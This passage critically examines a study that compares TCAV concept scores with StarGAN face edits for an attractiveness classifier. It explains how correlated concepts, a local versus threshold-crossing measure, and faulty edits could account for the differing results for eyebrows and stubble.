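Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts could explain the result for arched eyebrows. TCAV learns its vector from photographs as they were collected, and women with arched eyebrows may also wear more makeup. Suppose makeup raises the classifier's output by 0.3, arched eyebrows lower it by 0.05, and makeup is 40 percentage points more common on faces with arched eyebrows. For a simple concept vector, the output changes by −0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.07 per unit. If this holds for every face,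 the TCAV score is 1, although arching the eyebrows alone would lower the output.

Scoring women and men separately doesn't solve this problem, because the vector still reflects the correlations in the labelled photographs. A better test would be to train a new vector on faces with the same gender and makeup labels. If the TCAV score for arched eyebrows then fell sharply, correlated labels would be the likely cause.

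#### Different quantities

The two columns would differ even with perfect vectors and edits. TCAV measures whether a small change raises the output, while sufficiency measures whether a change is large enough to move the output across the decision threshold. Suppose the outputs for unattractive faces are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with the threshold at 0.5. A concept that adds 0.017 to every output gets a TCAV score of 1 but changes only 3.4% of the decisions. A concept that adds 0.3 on 60% of faces and subtracts 0.1 on the rest gets a score of 0.6 and changes 36% of the decisions.

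This could explain the low figure for adding arched eyebrows, but it doesn't easily explain the figures for removing them. TCAV indicates that removing arched eyebrows would lower the output for about 99% of the faces that have them. Removal should then almost never turn "unattractive" into "attractive", yet it did so for 8.5% of the women and 21.4% of the men. Either the classifier responds in one direction to a tiny change and in the other to a full edit, or the vector or the edit is wrong.

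#### Faulty edits

Bjøru and colleagues made the edits with StarGAN and checked them by looking at examples. They warn that StarGAN learned only two ages, young and old, so it may make a slightly older face look younger even when asked to change something else. The classifier could then label a face near the threshold "attractive" because it looks younger. An edit could also make other unrequested changes, such as adding makeup when asked for a smaller nose.

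The zeros in the table are evidence against the idea that StarGAN makes every face it edits look more attractive. When it removed bushy eyebrows, no face changed from unattractive to attractive. A general improvement could have gone undetected only if removing the bushy eyebrows cancelled it or if these faces were far from the classifier's threshold. An individual edit could still have changed other features of the face, or failed to make the intended change. If StarGAN barely altered the eyebrows in the edit meant to arch them, 3.4% would understate the effect of arched eyebrows.

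A researcher could separate these explanations by having people rate the edited faces for eyebrow shape, makeup and apparent age, and by comparing the classifier's outputs on those faces with its outputs on unedited reconstructions. If only the eyebrows changed, the concept vector would probably be at fault.

#### Stubble on women

Adding stubble changed the decision to "attractive" for 13.9% of the women, four times as many as adding arched eyebrows. The classifier may rate some women as more attractive with stubble, or its decision may have changed because of something else StarGAN did to the photographs. StarGAN was probably trained on few or no images of unattractive young women with stubble, so it may have drawn a shadow along the jaw, sharpened the face or made some other change. The test photographs included no such women, so the effect of removing stubble from them could not be tested.

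The results for men make it somewhat more plausible that stubble has a real effect. Adding stubble changed 11.7% of decisions about men to "attractive", while removing it changed none. Photographs of men with and without stubble are common, so those edits should be more reliable. TCAV's score of about 0.25 for both genders indicates the opposite effect, but its vector for stubble may largely reflect the difference between men and women.

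The 13.9% covers only women whom the classifier first called unattractive, so it leaves out any changes from "attractive" to "unattractive". Even with perfect edits, it would not show that stubble makes the classifier more likely to call women attractive on average. If stubble changed the label for 14 of 100 women first called unattractive and 40 of 100 first called attractive, the average effect on the decision would be (14 − 40)/200 = −0.13. Estimating the average effect would require adding stubble to both groups and counting the changes in both directions.
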